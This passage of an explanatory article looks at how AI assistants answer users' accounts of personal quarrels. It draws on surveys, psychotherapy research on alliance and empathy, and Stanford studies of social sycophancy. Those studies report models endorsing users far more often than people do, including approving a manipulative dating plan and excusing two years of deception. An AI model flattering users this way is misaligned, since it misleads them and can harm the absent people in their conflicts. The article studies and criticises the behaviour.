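# What an AI advisor should do when users describe their own interpersonal conflicts

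## How people bring their conflicts to an AI, and the replies open to it

An AI assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write fluent replies to users. People use assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to write code and look things up, and they also tell them about quarrels with partners, parents, friends and managers. Unlike a friend, who has often met the other person, the assistant has only a one-sided account. This is one party's description of the conflict, and the assistant has no way to hear the other's.

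Users want different things from the conversation. Some want to know who was in the wrong. Others want to know what to do, for instance whether to apologise first or stay away from a family wedding. Many ask what somebody meant. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a study of how language models answer that question, uses 24 short puzzles about new romances, teachers and students, workplace hierarchies and friendships that cross a line. In one, a woman laughs all evening at everything the narrator says, then leaves without mentioning meeting again. The researchers chose situations in which the available evidence could not confirm any single reading.

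Users also ask AI models for help with wording. Stanford (2026) reported that Myra Cheng, a researcher there, began to study how the models judge social dilemmas after learning that undergraduates were using them to draft breakup texts. A request for wording overlaps with a request for a verdict, though it looks more innocent. To draft a furious message to a user's brother, an assistant has to go along with the idea that he deserves it, at least while drafting.

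In *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, Tseng and Liang (2026) studied people who ask chatbots about sex, dating and relationships. They surveyed 25 of them, collected 90 example prompts and interviewed 17 people. They describe the roles users imagine for the AI and the risks users see, including flattery and overreliance. Users phrased their prompts according to folk theories, their own explanations of how the system works, and had developed tactics to get around the AI's limitations. A sample of 25 people who already use AI this way cannot show how common such caution is, but it does show that some of them want more than agreement.

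### How many people ask, and how many act on the answer

The highest estimate of how often people bring interpersonal problems to an AI comes from an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to *The New York Times*. According to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), the document classifies about 15% of ChatGPT conversations as requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) gives the same figures. Together, they imply that roughly 7% of all ChatGPT conversations seek advice on interpersonal problems.

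Anthropic's figure for its own assistant is about a tenth of that. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classed about 6% of some 639,000 conversations as requests for personal guidance, and 12% of those as being about relationships, or 0.7% of the total. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. Anthropic counted only people who asked what they themselves should do, and filed each conversation under its main topic, so a request for help interpreting a text message might not count. People may also use the two products for different things.

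Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an independent count, covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that an opt-in panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest of its 28 subjects, at one conversation in ten, so relationships can be the main subject of at most about a tenth of these conversations. This rough ceiling is compatible with both figures, 7% and 0.7%.

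Surveys give higher figures than counts of conversations because they count people, so someone who asks once a year counts as much as someone who asks every night. One in five Americans aged 18 to 29 have used chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026). Survey questions also tend to group quarrels with other troubles. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), for example, combines talking through relationship problems and asking for help with important decisions in a single item, so its results can't show how many people asked about a quarrel.

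In a Social Market Foundation poll, more than half of the UK adults who had turned to AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family (Christian Daily International, *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 2026). When a South Korean recruitment platform asked 1,110 young job seekers whom they turn to first with a worry, friends came first at 31% and generative AI second at 26%, ahead of family at 18% and romantic partners at 13% (Kim Da-woon, *I like you better than people*, iNews24, 2026).

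*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial of whether people act on an AI's advice. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, recruited 2,302 people in a sample representative of the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. The share was 70.5% among those who had actually discussed relationships and 62% among those who rated their problem as very severe. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

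These are self-reports, and 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Much of the headline figure may therefore reflect how readily people say yes to such a question, or how easy it is to follow a gardening tip. The trial also instructed the model to give useful advice, and everyday chats may lack such instructions. Even on a cautious reading, many people act on a chatbot's suggestions, and the trial found no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. When the suggestion concerns a quarrel, acting on it also affects someone who took no part in the conversation.

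### Four things a reply can do

A user misses a sister's birthday dinner because of work, and the sister stops replying to messages. The user tells the assistant this much and asks, "She's being dramatic, right?"

An assistant can be kind in several ways, which commit it to very different things. It can validate the user's feelings by saying they make sense given what the user experienced, without judging who was right. It can endorse what the user did or plans to do. It can accept the user's account as fact and build on it. Or it can judge the absent person.

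| What the reply does | Example | What the assistant takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the feeling | "Silence from a sister is hard to sit with. It makes sense that it's getting to you." | That the silence bothers the user |
| Endorses the action | "You were right to put work first that night." | That the work could not wait, and that it mattered more than the dinner |
| Accepts the account as fact | "Since she's cut you off over one dinner, how long do you want to wait before you write again?" | That the dinner is the reason for the silence, and the whole reason |
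| Gives a verdict on the sister | "Yes, she's being dramatic." | That her reaction is out of proportion to what happened |

The first reply only acknowledges the user's distress. The user is the best available source on how they feel, so the assistant can do this while knowing nothing about the job, the dinner or the sister. A rough test is to imagine the sister reading each reply. She could accept every word of the first and still be furious about the dinner, but she would find something to dispute in each of the other three.

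Accepting the account is the easiest of the four to miss, because the example sounds practical and contains no praise or blame. But the user knows only that the sister has stopped replying, and is inferring why. This may have been the third family occasion in a row that the user missed, or the user may have promised to come and never called, or the sister may have troubles of her own that week. By asking how long to wait, the assistant helps the user plan around a guess without examining these other possibilities.

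An AI can also endorse the user's action without criticizing the sister ("You had to work, and she has every right to be hurt"), or criticize the sister without endorsing the action ("She's overreacting, but you should have called"). Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, note that ELEPHANT, a framework for testing language models, already treats emotional validation, moral endorsement and acceptance of the user's framing as separate dimensions.

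In ordinary speech, validating a user's feelings can sound much like judging the other person. "It makes sense that you're hurt by her silence" validates a feeling. "It makes sense that you're hurt by her overreaction" sounds just as warm, but it also judges her behavior. So does "anyone would be upset at being treated like that", because "treated like that" implies that the user was treated badly. An assistant can move from the first sentence to the others without changing its tone, and a user who came hoping for agreement will probably hear it.

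The assistant can also challenge the user by disputing their reading of events or saying that they acted wrongly. "Is it possible that she's hurt, not dramatic?" is a mild challenge. "No, you let her down" is a harsh one, and it is also a verdict based on the same few facts as "yes, she's being dramatic".

### When affirmation becomes sycophancy

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users too much sycophancy. They first studied it mostly on questions of fact, where the error is easy to check, such as when a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the assistant agrees. Whether a sister is being dramatic can't be looked up, and the useful term for cases like this is social sycophancy, which means excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image. Cheng (2025) points out that people often bring interpersonal troubles to an advisor hoping for an outside,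 unbiased opinion, and warns that unwarranted affirmation lets them act on a selective reading of their own experience.

The difficulty with this definition is the word "excessive", because some affirmation is deserved. If a user has left a partner who hit them, "you were right to leave" endorses an action but is not excessive.

Li and colleagues at Duke University count a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. First, the user gives a cue by expressing a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, openly or by implication. Second, the model shifts meaningfully towards that cue, which can mean agreeing, amplifying the emotion, proceeding as if a premise were true, or leaving out a correction. A friendly tone alone does not qualify. Third, the shift damages what they call epistemic integrity, roughly the quality of the model's judgment. For example, the model might fail to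 examine a premise, express more confidence than the evidence allows, or omit relevant alternatives.

"She's being dramatic, right?" is a leading question, the plainest kind of cue. The reply "Yes, she's being dramatic" moves towards that cue and meets the third condition in several ways, because the assistant has examined nothing, expressed no doubt and mentioned no other explanation for the silence. The phrase "Since she's cut you off over one dinner" fits what Li and colleagues call premise endorsement, where a model builds on an assumption it should have checked. The validating reply moves towards the user's emotion without compromising the assistant's judgment, so by their rule it is appropriate empathy.

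Under the rule, "yes, she's being dramatic" would count as sycophantic even if the sister really were overreacting, because the assistant had no grounds for saying so. The rule also covers changes of mind. Suppose the assistant first says that it cannot tell whether the sister is overreacting, then agrees that she is after the user objects. The change is reasonable if the user's objection (usually called pushback) contained new evidence, but sycophantic if it contained only irritation.

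The only support so far for using the proposal as a measurement tool is a pilot in which annotators applied the rule to 48 items, and Li and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The rule also covers only one kind of error. An assistant that contradicts every user never shifts towards a cue, so it never counts as sycophantic, even if its judgments are poor.

A reply that validates and then stops is harder to judge. The user asked a direct question, and a warm reply that doesn't answer it may leave them thinking that the assistant agrees with them. Li and colleagues have a category for validation that misleads, and they note that in some contexts validation can take the place of a correction. So a sentence that is harmless on its own may do harm if the reply leaves out what should come after it. People who accept all of the distinctions above can still disagree about what the assistant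 should say next.

There are four main views on how an AI advisor should reply. The first is that it should begin by validating the user's feelings, because people who feel understood are more willing to look at their own part in a conflict. The second is that it should tell users when they seem to be in the wrong, because easy agreement makes them surer of themselves and slower to repair the relationship. The third is that it should help the user think and find out more without giving a verdict, because it has only one side of the story and cannot know who was at fault. The fourth is that it should look for signs of danger before doing anything else, because advice that suits a quarrel over a missed dinner can endanger a user whose partner is violent or controlling.

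## The case for validating first: evidence from psychotherapy

Therapists face a version of the AI advisor's problem. A client in individual therapy describes a quarrel with a husband or a mother, and the therapist hears only that side of it, but the client eventually has to look at their own part. Many therapists think they should start with the client's feelings, because a client who expects blame spends the conversation arguing against it. Such a client dwells on what the other person did, leaves out their own actions, and hears questions as accusations. Once clients feel understood, they have less to defend, so they tell more of the story, including the unflattering parts, and can take a critical remark as help.

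On this view, a user who missed the birthday dinner and is told "No, you let her down" will mostly defend the job and the deadline. If the advisor first acknowledges how hard the sister's silence is, the user might mention having promised to come and never calling. Proponents recommend validating first because of what they hope the advisor can say next, so the evidence has to cover both steps.

### The alliance and its three parts

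Most of the relevant research concerns the therapeutic alliance. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) describes the psychologist Edward Bordin's influential account of it from the 1970s, in which client and therapist agree on the goals of the therapy, agree on the tasks that should lead there, and have a bond. For a client who has fallen out with a sister, the goal might be to be on speaking terms by the summer, and a task might be to go back over their last phone call. Researchers usually measure the alliance with questionnaire items such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on".

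Warmth is only one of the three parts of the alliance, and none of them requires the therapist to share the client's opinions. Flückiger and colleagues add that agreeing on goals does not mean accepting whatever the client proposes, and that a strong alliance often comes out of negotiation. In their example, a client in the fifth session of treatment for anxiety wants the therapist to say what to do. The therapist thanks the client for the trust and replies that they first need a common understanding of the situation. The client then calls the diary they had agreed on "damned silly stuff". The therapist acknowledges that it is hard work but doesn't drop the subject, and the client turns out to be afraid of what an honest look might bring up.

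Flückiger and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients. In face-to-face therapy, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that correlation shows that about 8% of the variation in outcome goes along with variation in alliance. The other 92% goes along with other factors, such as how ill clients were, what else happened in their lives and measurement error.

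The eight per cent figure is easier to judge as a comparison between clients. If alliance and outcome scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of this size means that about 59 of every 100 clients with an above-average alliance also do better than average, against 41 of every 100 with a below-average one. The advantage is modest but very dependable. Earlier meta-analyses found correlations between 0.21 and 0.28, the correlation hardly varied between schools of therapy, and only 2% of the 295 results were negative.

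It is harder to show that the alliance causes the improvement. Clients who are already getting better may warm to their therapist, and researchers cannot ethically assign people to a bad relationship. Flückiger and colleagues therefore relied on indirect checks. In 66 studies, adjusting for factors such as the severity of clients' problems at the start and their early progress lowered the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22. *Psychotherapy Works*, a review of the field, also reports that therapists whose alliances are better on average get somewhat better results, which is hard to explain by a few agreeable clients.

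The alliance and patients' symptoms probably influence each other. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* describes a meta-analysis that followed the same patients through their first seven sessions and found effects in both directions. So the alliance very likely accounts for some of the patients' improvement. But the alliance involves the whole working relationship, and these figures can't isolate what a validating sentence contributes to it.

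### Feeling understood

Empathy is closer than the alliance to what an AI can offer in a single reply. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples totaling 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome, about the same as for the alliance. The two findings overlap, since clients who feel understood tend to rate the alliance highly too.

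In these studies, ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately therapists judged what clients were thinking and feeling. One explanation is that clients benefit more from feeling understood than from actually being understood. Another is that clients who like their therapist rate everything about them favourably. If the first explanation is right, an AI could comfort a user even when it has badly misread their situation, which is a good reason to keep its comfort separate from its advice.

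A later meta-analysis suggests that adding a sympathetic sentence may not be enough to get the benefit. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) examined one technique, the empathic reflection, in which the therapist tells the client what they have understood ("You felt shut out"). Across 43 samples with 2,710 clients, the correlation between the use of reflections and how well the sessions and the therapy went was about 0.02. It was close to zero for the client's next remark, for ratings after the session and for results at the end of treatment.

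The studies in that meta-analysis counted reflections regardless of how skilful they were, and Elliott and colleagues argue that whether a reflection helps depends on timing, delivery and adjustment. They draw on close readings of therapy transcripts, where a successful exchange has three steps: the client describes a problem, the therapist offers an understanding of it, and the client confirms or rejects it. In one failed exchange, the therapist guesses at the self-criticism behind a client's feelings of failure. The client is silent, sighs, waits almost nine seconds and answers "no". A therapist trained to listen for such signals would have noticed the disagreement before the client said so.

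A text-only chatbot can't hear a user sigh or pause, and a user who feels misread may just close the window. Elliott and colleagues' advice to therapists therefore applies even more strongly to an AI. They say a therapist should be more tentative the further a reflection goes beyond what the client has said, and should correct it openly when it misses. An assistant that opens every reply with "That sounds really hard" follows neither rule, and it uses reflection in the form that did not predict outcomes in therapy.

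### Repairing a strained conversation

Advisors who eventually challenge people will sometimes offend them. Therapists call the result an alliance rupture, which can be a disagreement about goals, a client who stops cooperating or a strain in the bond. In *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, Eubanks, Muran and Safran (2019) compared patients whose ruptures were repaired with patients whose ruptures were not. Across 11 studies with 1,314 patients, repair correlated with better outcomes (r = 0.29). With so few studies the estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.47. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) raises the surprising possibility that a repaired rupture helps patients more than a relationship with no ruptures.

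If repairing a rift with their therapist helps patients recover, an advisor has less reason to avoid every disagreement. But patients who can repair a rift may be the ones who would have recovered anyway. In six studies with 276 trainees and supervisees, Eubanks, Muran and Safran found no significant benefit to patients from training therapists to repair rifts.

In Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), raters judged how a therapist should respond to a rupture. They generally thought that pressing for change, for instance by pointing out a pattern in the client's behavior, was less effective during the rupture but effective in later sessions. This suggests that when a user reacts angrily to a challenge, an AI's next reply should deal with the anger before returning to the point.

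An advisor can respond to the user's anger without withdrawing its point. It can apologize for its tone by saying, "That came across as harsher than I meant, and I can see why it stung." If it said, "You're right, she is being dramatic," it would be abandoning its judgment. That would be sycophantic under Li and colleagues' rule, since the user has expressed irritation but offered no new facts. A therapist can leave the point for next week, but a chatbot may never get another chance to raise it.

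### Two therapies that combine acceptance with pressure to change

In dialectical behavior therapy, validation is an explicit technique with limits. The psychologist Marsha Linehan developed the treatment for people at high risk of suicide, after finding that when therapy steadily pushed for change, clients concluded that their therapists didn't understand how bad things were. Acceptance alone was no better, because it didn't change the lives that were making them suicidal. Therapists therefore alternate between acceptance and pushing for change. In the 1990s Linehan described six levels of validation, each more demanding for the therapist than the last.

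| Level | What the therapist does | With the user who missed the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listens closely | Responds to the details the user gave, and not to family quarrels in general |
| 2 | Reflects what the client said | "She's stopped replying, and you don't know where you stand." |
| 3 | Puts into words what the client has not said | "I wonder if part of you is worried about how she took it." |
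| 4 | Makes sense of the reaction through the client's past | "If silence meant trouble when you were growing up, no wonder this gets to you." |
| 5 | Makes sense of the reaction as a normal response to the present situation | "Most people would be unsettled if a sister stopped answering." |
| 6 | Treats the client as an equal who can take a straight answer | "You asked me directly, so: I don't think we know yet that she's being dramatic." |

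At the last level, validation means replying honestly, even when the reply isn't soothing. Linehan considers it invalidating to treat someone as too fragile for honesty.

At each of these levels, the therapist should validate only what is valid, because a reaction can make sense in one respect and not in another. The user's distress is understandable, but the belief that the sister is putting on a show has no support so far, and a furious message would probably make things worse. The therapist looks for the part that makes sense, tells the client that it does, and questions the rest or leaves it alone.

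An AI is most likely to slip into judging the sister at level 5, because whether a reaction is normal depends on what happened. A therapist may learn more about that over months. An AI that has heard only one side can validate the user's reaction at level 5 when it rests on facts the sister would not dispute, such as her silence, but should stay below that level when it rests on claims about her motives.

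William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, for people who were ambivalent about giving something up, at first mostly alcohol. It is based on the idea that these people already have reasons both to change and not to change. If the counsellor argues for change, the client argues against it, and people tend to believe what they hear themselves say. Counsellors therefore treat resistance as a sign that they have pushed too hard. They reflect the objection, stress that the decision belongs to the client, and ask permission before offering information or an opinion.

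Counsellors who use motivational interviewing are selective about what they accept and reflect back. They listen for "change talk", the client's own reasons to act differently, and reflect it more than "sustain talk", the reasons to carry on as before. Suppose a user writes, "She always does this. I mean, I could have rung her, but I was exhausted." An assistant could respond to any part of that with the same warmth. "It's draining when she always does this" strengthens the complaint. "You were exhausted, and you also wish you'd rung" stays nearly as close to the user's words and keeps the phone call in the conversation, although "wish" is a guess that the user should be free to reject.

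The evidence for this refinement is thin. In their 2023 review, Elliott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.12 for reflections of change talk, which was higher than for reflections in general but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Much of the recent research on reflections comes from the treatment of substance misuse, where both parties know which change they are discussing, whereas in a family quarrel it may be unclear whether the user should change at all.

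### What confrontation does

Miller, Gayle Benefield and Scott Tonigan tested the opposite approach in 1993. They offered 42 problem drinkers a check-up on their drinking and randomly varied whether the counsellor gave the feedback in a confrontational or a client-centred style, while a third group waited. Clients resisted markedly more when the counsellor was confrontational. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later, with a strong correlation of 0.65.

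Advocates of validation often cite that figure, but the trial was inconclusive. On average, the two styles reduced drinking equally well. The correlation may partly reflect reverse causation, because a client who dismisses the feedback gives the counsellor more to confront.

Gerald Patterson and Marion Forgatch addressed that problem in 1985, in work with parents of children who behaved badly. Therapists deliberately started and stopped teaching and confronting the parents during treatment. The parents became less cooperative when the therapists taught and confronted them, a change that is hard to explain by the parents' temperament. The study measured cooperation during sessions, though, and a parent who resists a remark in a session may still act on it later.

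In an experiment by Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti (2011), 60 students did stressful mental arithmetic and told the experimenter how they felt. The experimenter either treated those feelings as understandable or dismissed them. Students whose feelings were dismissed reported more negative emotion and had higher heart rates and skin conductance, two bodily signs of arousal. This is better evidence of cause than the therapy correlations because the students were randomly assigned to each response.

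However, the study supports only the first half of the argument. Validated students were calmer than invalidated ones, but without a neutral group it is unclear whether validation calmed students or dismissal upset them. The experimenter also never criticised the students afterwards, so the study cannot show that calmer people listen better. The students were frustrated with arithmetic, so sympathising with them wronged nobody, but sympathy with anger at a person, such as an absent sister, can turn into agreement that the person deserves it. Research on venting examines whether such sympathy also keeps the anger going.

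### Whether the evidence carries over to chatbots

Therapists and clients meet repeatedly and work towards agreed goals. A user may send one message, read the reply and leave, and may want only to hear that their sister is dramatic. Flückiger and colleagues say the alliance develops over time, and stress that no single response counts as "the alliance". They also found that the alliance correlated less strongly with outcome when measured in the first five sessions (0.22) than near the end of therapy (0.30), and even those early sessions involved far more contact than most chats.

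Therapy researchers also measure mostly the client's own condition, such as depression, anxiety or drinking, rather than the client's relationships. A client can feel much better while treating a sister worse, and some therapists do harm their clients' relationships. Studies could find a strong link between alliance and recovery without detecting either problem.

People report at least moderately strong alliances with chatbots. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. After six weeks, users rated their alliance with it at 3.96 out of 5. The average was about 3.6 in a trial of Therabot, a similar chatbot, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, which also notes that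 most chatbot studies did not measure the alliance directly.

In the Ash study, users' ratings of the alliance after two weeks accounted for 9% of the variation in depression at week six and 11% of the variation in anxiety, close to the 8% for human therapists. This suggests that the pattern from therapy carries over, but the study had no control group, and people who were already improving by week two may have liked the chatbot more as a result. 48% of users were in a group that did not respond to the chatbot. Hull and Zhang work for Slingshot AI.

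A randomised trial gives firmer evidence that a chatbot can help, but it doesn't show that the alliance is the reason. *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026) compared a 12-week programme on the Kai platform with group therapy and a waiting list among distressed university students in Israel. ConsultantLive reports that 995 students took part and that anxiety fell more with the AI than in either other group. According to ReachMD, students who felt a stronger alliance used the platform more, but the link between alliance and symptoms was indirect. EurekAlert! notes that Kai also has a human support team on call around the clock, so students were not relying on a chatbot alone.

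An advisor may benefit most from knowing which part of the alliance matters. In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) studied 117 adults with cancer who used a relaxation app with a scripted chatbot, Lumy, designed to express empathy and respect. Users rated the bond at 4.04 out of 5, higher than agreement on goals (3.46) or tasks (2.79). But agreement on goals and tasks predicted lower distress six weeks later (correlations of −0.19 and −0.20), while the bond did not reliably predict it (−0.10).

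The gap between those correlations could be chance in a sample of 117. So many users also rated the bond near the maximum that the ratings varied too little to predict much. But Schläpfer and colleagues cite earlier studies of online programmes that found the same pattern. If this pattern holds, chatbots are already good at the part of the alliance that matters least, and agreeing with users on the purpose of the conversation would help more than strengthening the bond.

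Warmth seems to keep people talking. In a review of chatbots for depression, Huang et al. (2026) found that emotional responsiveness was associated with better adherence, although the chatbots' overall effect on depression was not statistically significant. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of users, found that those with a stronger alliance with their chatbot used it more often. Some respondents also listed sycophancy among their bad experiences. People may use a chatbot often because it helps or merely because it is pleasant. High alliance scores don't show which, because a chatbot that agreed with everything might get them too.

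Validation may also be worth less when it comes from a machine. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested a prototype with 125 people, who described it as emotionally validating but complained of limited personalisation and depth. The paper cites theoretical work on why the therapeutic alliance may function differently with chatbots, which lack a human therapist's standing. A therapist's validation is reassuring because the therapist could have disapproved, so users who suspect that a chatbot validates everyone have less reason to be reassured.

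### A trial with people in troubled relationships

The closest test of validate-first advice on actual conflicts is a trial of Amanda, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, recruited 258 people who had a specific problem with their partner. The researchers instructed Amanda to reflect what the person said, provide validation and empathy, ask one question at a time and offer no advice until after at least ten exchanges. Half of the participants talked to Amanda, and the other half spent about as long on a writing exercise in which they described a recent disagreement and then reconsidered it as a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone.

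Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, including relationship satisfaction and communication about the problem, and most of the gains had lasted or grown two weeks later. The researchers had predicted that Amanda would do better, but it mostly didn't. Right after the session, Amanda's users reported less of a pattern in which their partner raises a problem and they withdraw, but that difference was gone by the follow-up. The writing group was less distressed overall, but it had also been less distressed before the trial began.

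Validation was therefore not necessary for these gains, since the writing exercise included no sympathy, started with the outside view, and worked about as well. There is also no sign that a long validating opening made things worse. Because every participant received one of the two treatments, some of the improvement may reflect the passage of time.

Participants' ratings of Amanda suggest a weakness in the approach. They gave it 4.59 out of 5 for not making them feel judged and 4.46 for a supportive tone, but 3.64 for new insights or perspectives. Amanda created the conditions that are supposed to help people hear something uncomfortable, but it seems to have offered them less that was new. Giving users the same criticism with and without validation first would test the view's central claim directly, but neither this trial nor the other chatbot studies did so.

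### What a validate-first reply looks like

The user who missed the dinner has asked, "She's being dramatic, right?" A reply that follows this evidence might read:

> "It's hard when a sister goes quiet and you can't tell what she's thinking. I don't know whether she's being dramatic, because so far I only know about the dinner and the silence. What did you say to her when you realised you wouldn't make it?"

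The first sentence validates the user's distress without claiming anything the sister would dispute. The second answers the question, so the user doesn't mistake sympathy for a yes. The third invites the user to describe their own part without accusing them of anything. If they reply, "I texted her the next morning", the assistant can use what they volunteered to challenge them: "I can see why you put off that message. Finding out the next day may have hurt her more than your absence did."

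Validating first and challenging later assumes that the user will write back. Amanda's users had agreed to talk for 20 to 30 minutes, but someone who wants agreement may leave after the first reply, with their distress acknowledged and their own part in the conflict unexamined. An assistant that can't count on a second message has to include some of the challenge in its first reply, such as, "If she didn't hear from you that evening, that may be what hurt, and you could apologise for it without agreeing that she should stop speaking to you." The drawback is that the user reads this sentence a few seconds after the sympathetic one, so feeling understood has little time to have the effect therapists expect.

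## The case for challenging the user: experiments with AI that takes sides

An advisor that can't count on a second message could also lead with the criticism, and some researchers would have it do so in any case. They reason that people ask for advice partly to learn what they have missed. A user who writes "She's being dramatic, right?" about their sister has some doubt, or they wouldn't ask. The doubt is uncomfortable but useful, because it may lead them to call her. Answering "Yes, she is" removes the doubt, so the user feels better but has less reason to call.

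The social psychologist Anat Perry calls this kind of discomfort social friction. In a 2026 commentary in *Science*, *In defense of social friction*, Perry argues that sycophantic AI distorts people's social judgments and behaviour. On this view, someone who hurts a friend normally finds out because the friend objects or goes quiet, and this discomfort pushes them to make amends and take more care next time. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," Perry said in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Perry expects people to become worse at dealing with others if they get too much agreeable feedback.

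That prediction would take years to test, but an afternoon is enough to test the narrower claim that an agreeable reply makes people less willing to mend the quarrel they have just described. A team led by Myra Cheng at Stanford has tested it.

### How often the models took the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, endorsed what users had done or meant to do. They used three sets of prompts, one of which came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong.

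| Prompts | Number | People's endorsement rate | Models' average endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts by people whom the forum found to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

The article's headline result is that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, and Scientific American wrote that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely" to do so. The figure is a difference in percentage points. Stanford explains that it covers the open requests and the Reddit posts, where the models exceeded people by 48 and 51 points. It can't be a relative increase, which is undefined for the Reddit posts because people's rate there was zero. A 49% relative increase would also mean that the models endorsed about 58% of users on the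 open requests. They endorsed 87%, more than twice the human rate, so the usual wording makes the gap sound smaller than it was.

However, the 39% and 87% figures exclude most of the replies. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the replies and kept only those that openly approved or disapproved of the user's action, because human checkers could not reliably separate implicit approval from neutrality. According to an earlier version of the article, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), this step removed 57% to 86% of the models' replies to the open requests, depending on the model, and 68% of the human answers.

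Across all the replies, people openly disapproved of the user in 19% of their answers, while the 11 models did so in between 2% and 7% of theirs. Open approval varied much more. People approved in 12% of their answers, Mistral-7B, a small model, in 11%, and GPT-5 in about 39%. Nine of the models approved of users noticeably more often than people did. For anyone who thinks an advisor should challenge users, the lack of criticism matters more than the extra approval.

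The 51% rate on the Reddit posts is weaker evidence of bias towards the user than it looks. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and told the models to give only a verdict for or against. Random guessing would also have cleared about half of those authors. On its own, the figure shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but poor judgment could explain that as easily as bias. When the models could answer at length, the rate was 56%.

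The average for the harmful statements was 47%, but individual models ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. The biggest category was harm to a relationship. One user planned to make a man start every video call, and then perhaps keep him waiting indefinitely without a reason. GPT-5 replied, "It's okay to set that boundary." Gemini called the plan passive-aggressive and warned that it would probably damage the relationship.

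The models seldom wrote "you're right". In an example from Stanford, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. A reply like that endorses the deception in a counsellor's language, and a user could easily mistake it for a considered outside opinion.

The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and some developers have reduced sycophancy, so the percentages describe that period. They also depend on the wording of the prompt. Stanford reports that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse over a long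 conversation. If so, single-prompt tests may understate it.

### Whether strangers are the right comparison

In July 2026, *Science* printed a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that affirming replies made people less willing to make amends, but questions the human responses used as a baseline. Meng argues that popular online comments and expert answers may not resemble ordinary social life, and that humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

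The objection has some force. Professional columnists wrote the human answers to only 39 of the 3,027 open requests. Nearly all the rest came from well-rated Reddit comments, whose authors risk nothing by being blunt and may win votes for it. A close friend who heard about the birthday dinner might well agree that the sister is being dramatic. If friends take sides as readily as chatbots do, a user who asks a chatbot instead of a friend gets no worse advice.

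Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people give the AI. Users treat the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, so no single baseline fits. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as neutral, and they found the same pattern when they used online crowdworkers as the comparison. They left open whether friends and relatives would side with the user more or less than strangers do.

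This is a good answer for an advisor, since someone who wants loyalty can usually find it elsewhere. But Meng's letter narrows the claim. The models sided with users more than strangers did, but nobody has compared the models with the people those users would otherwise have asked.

### What agreement did to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments to measure how an agreeing or disapproving reply affects the person who reads it. The choice of baseline doesn't affect these experiments. The participants were English speakers in the United States, 2,405 in total.

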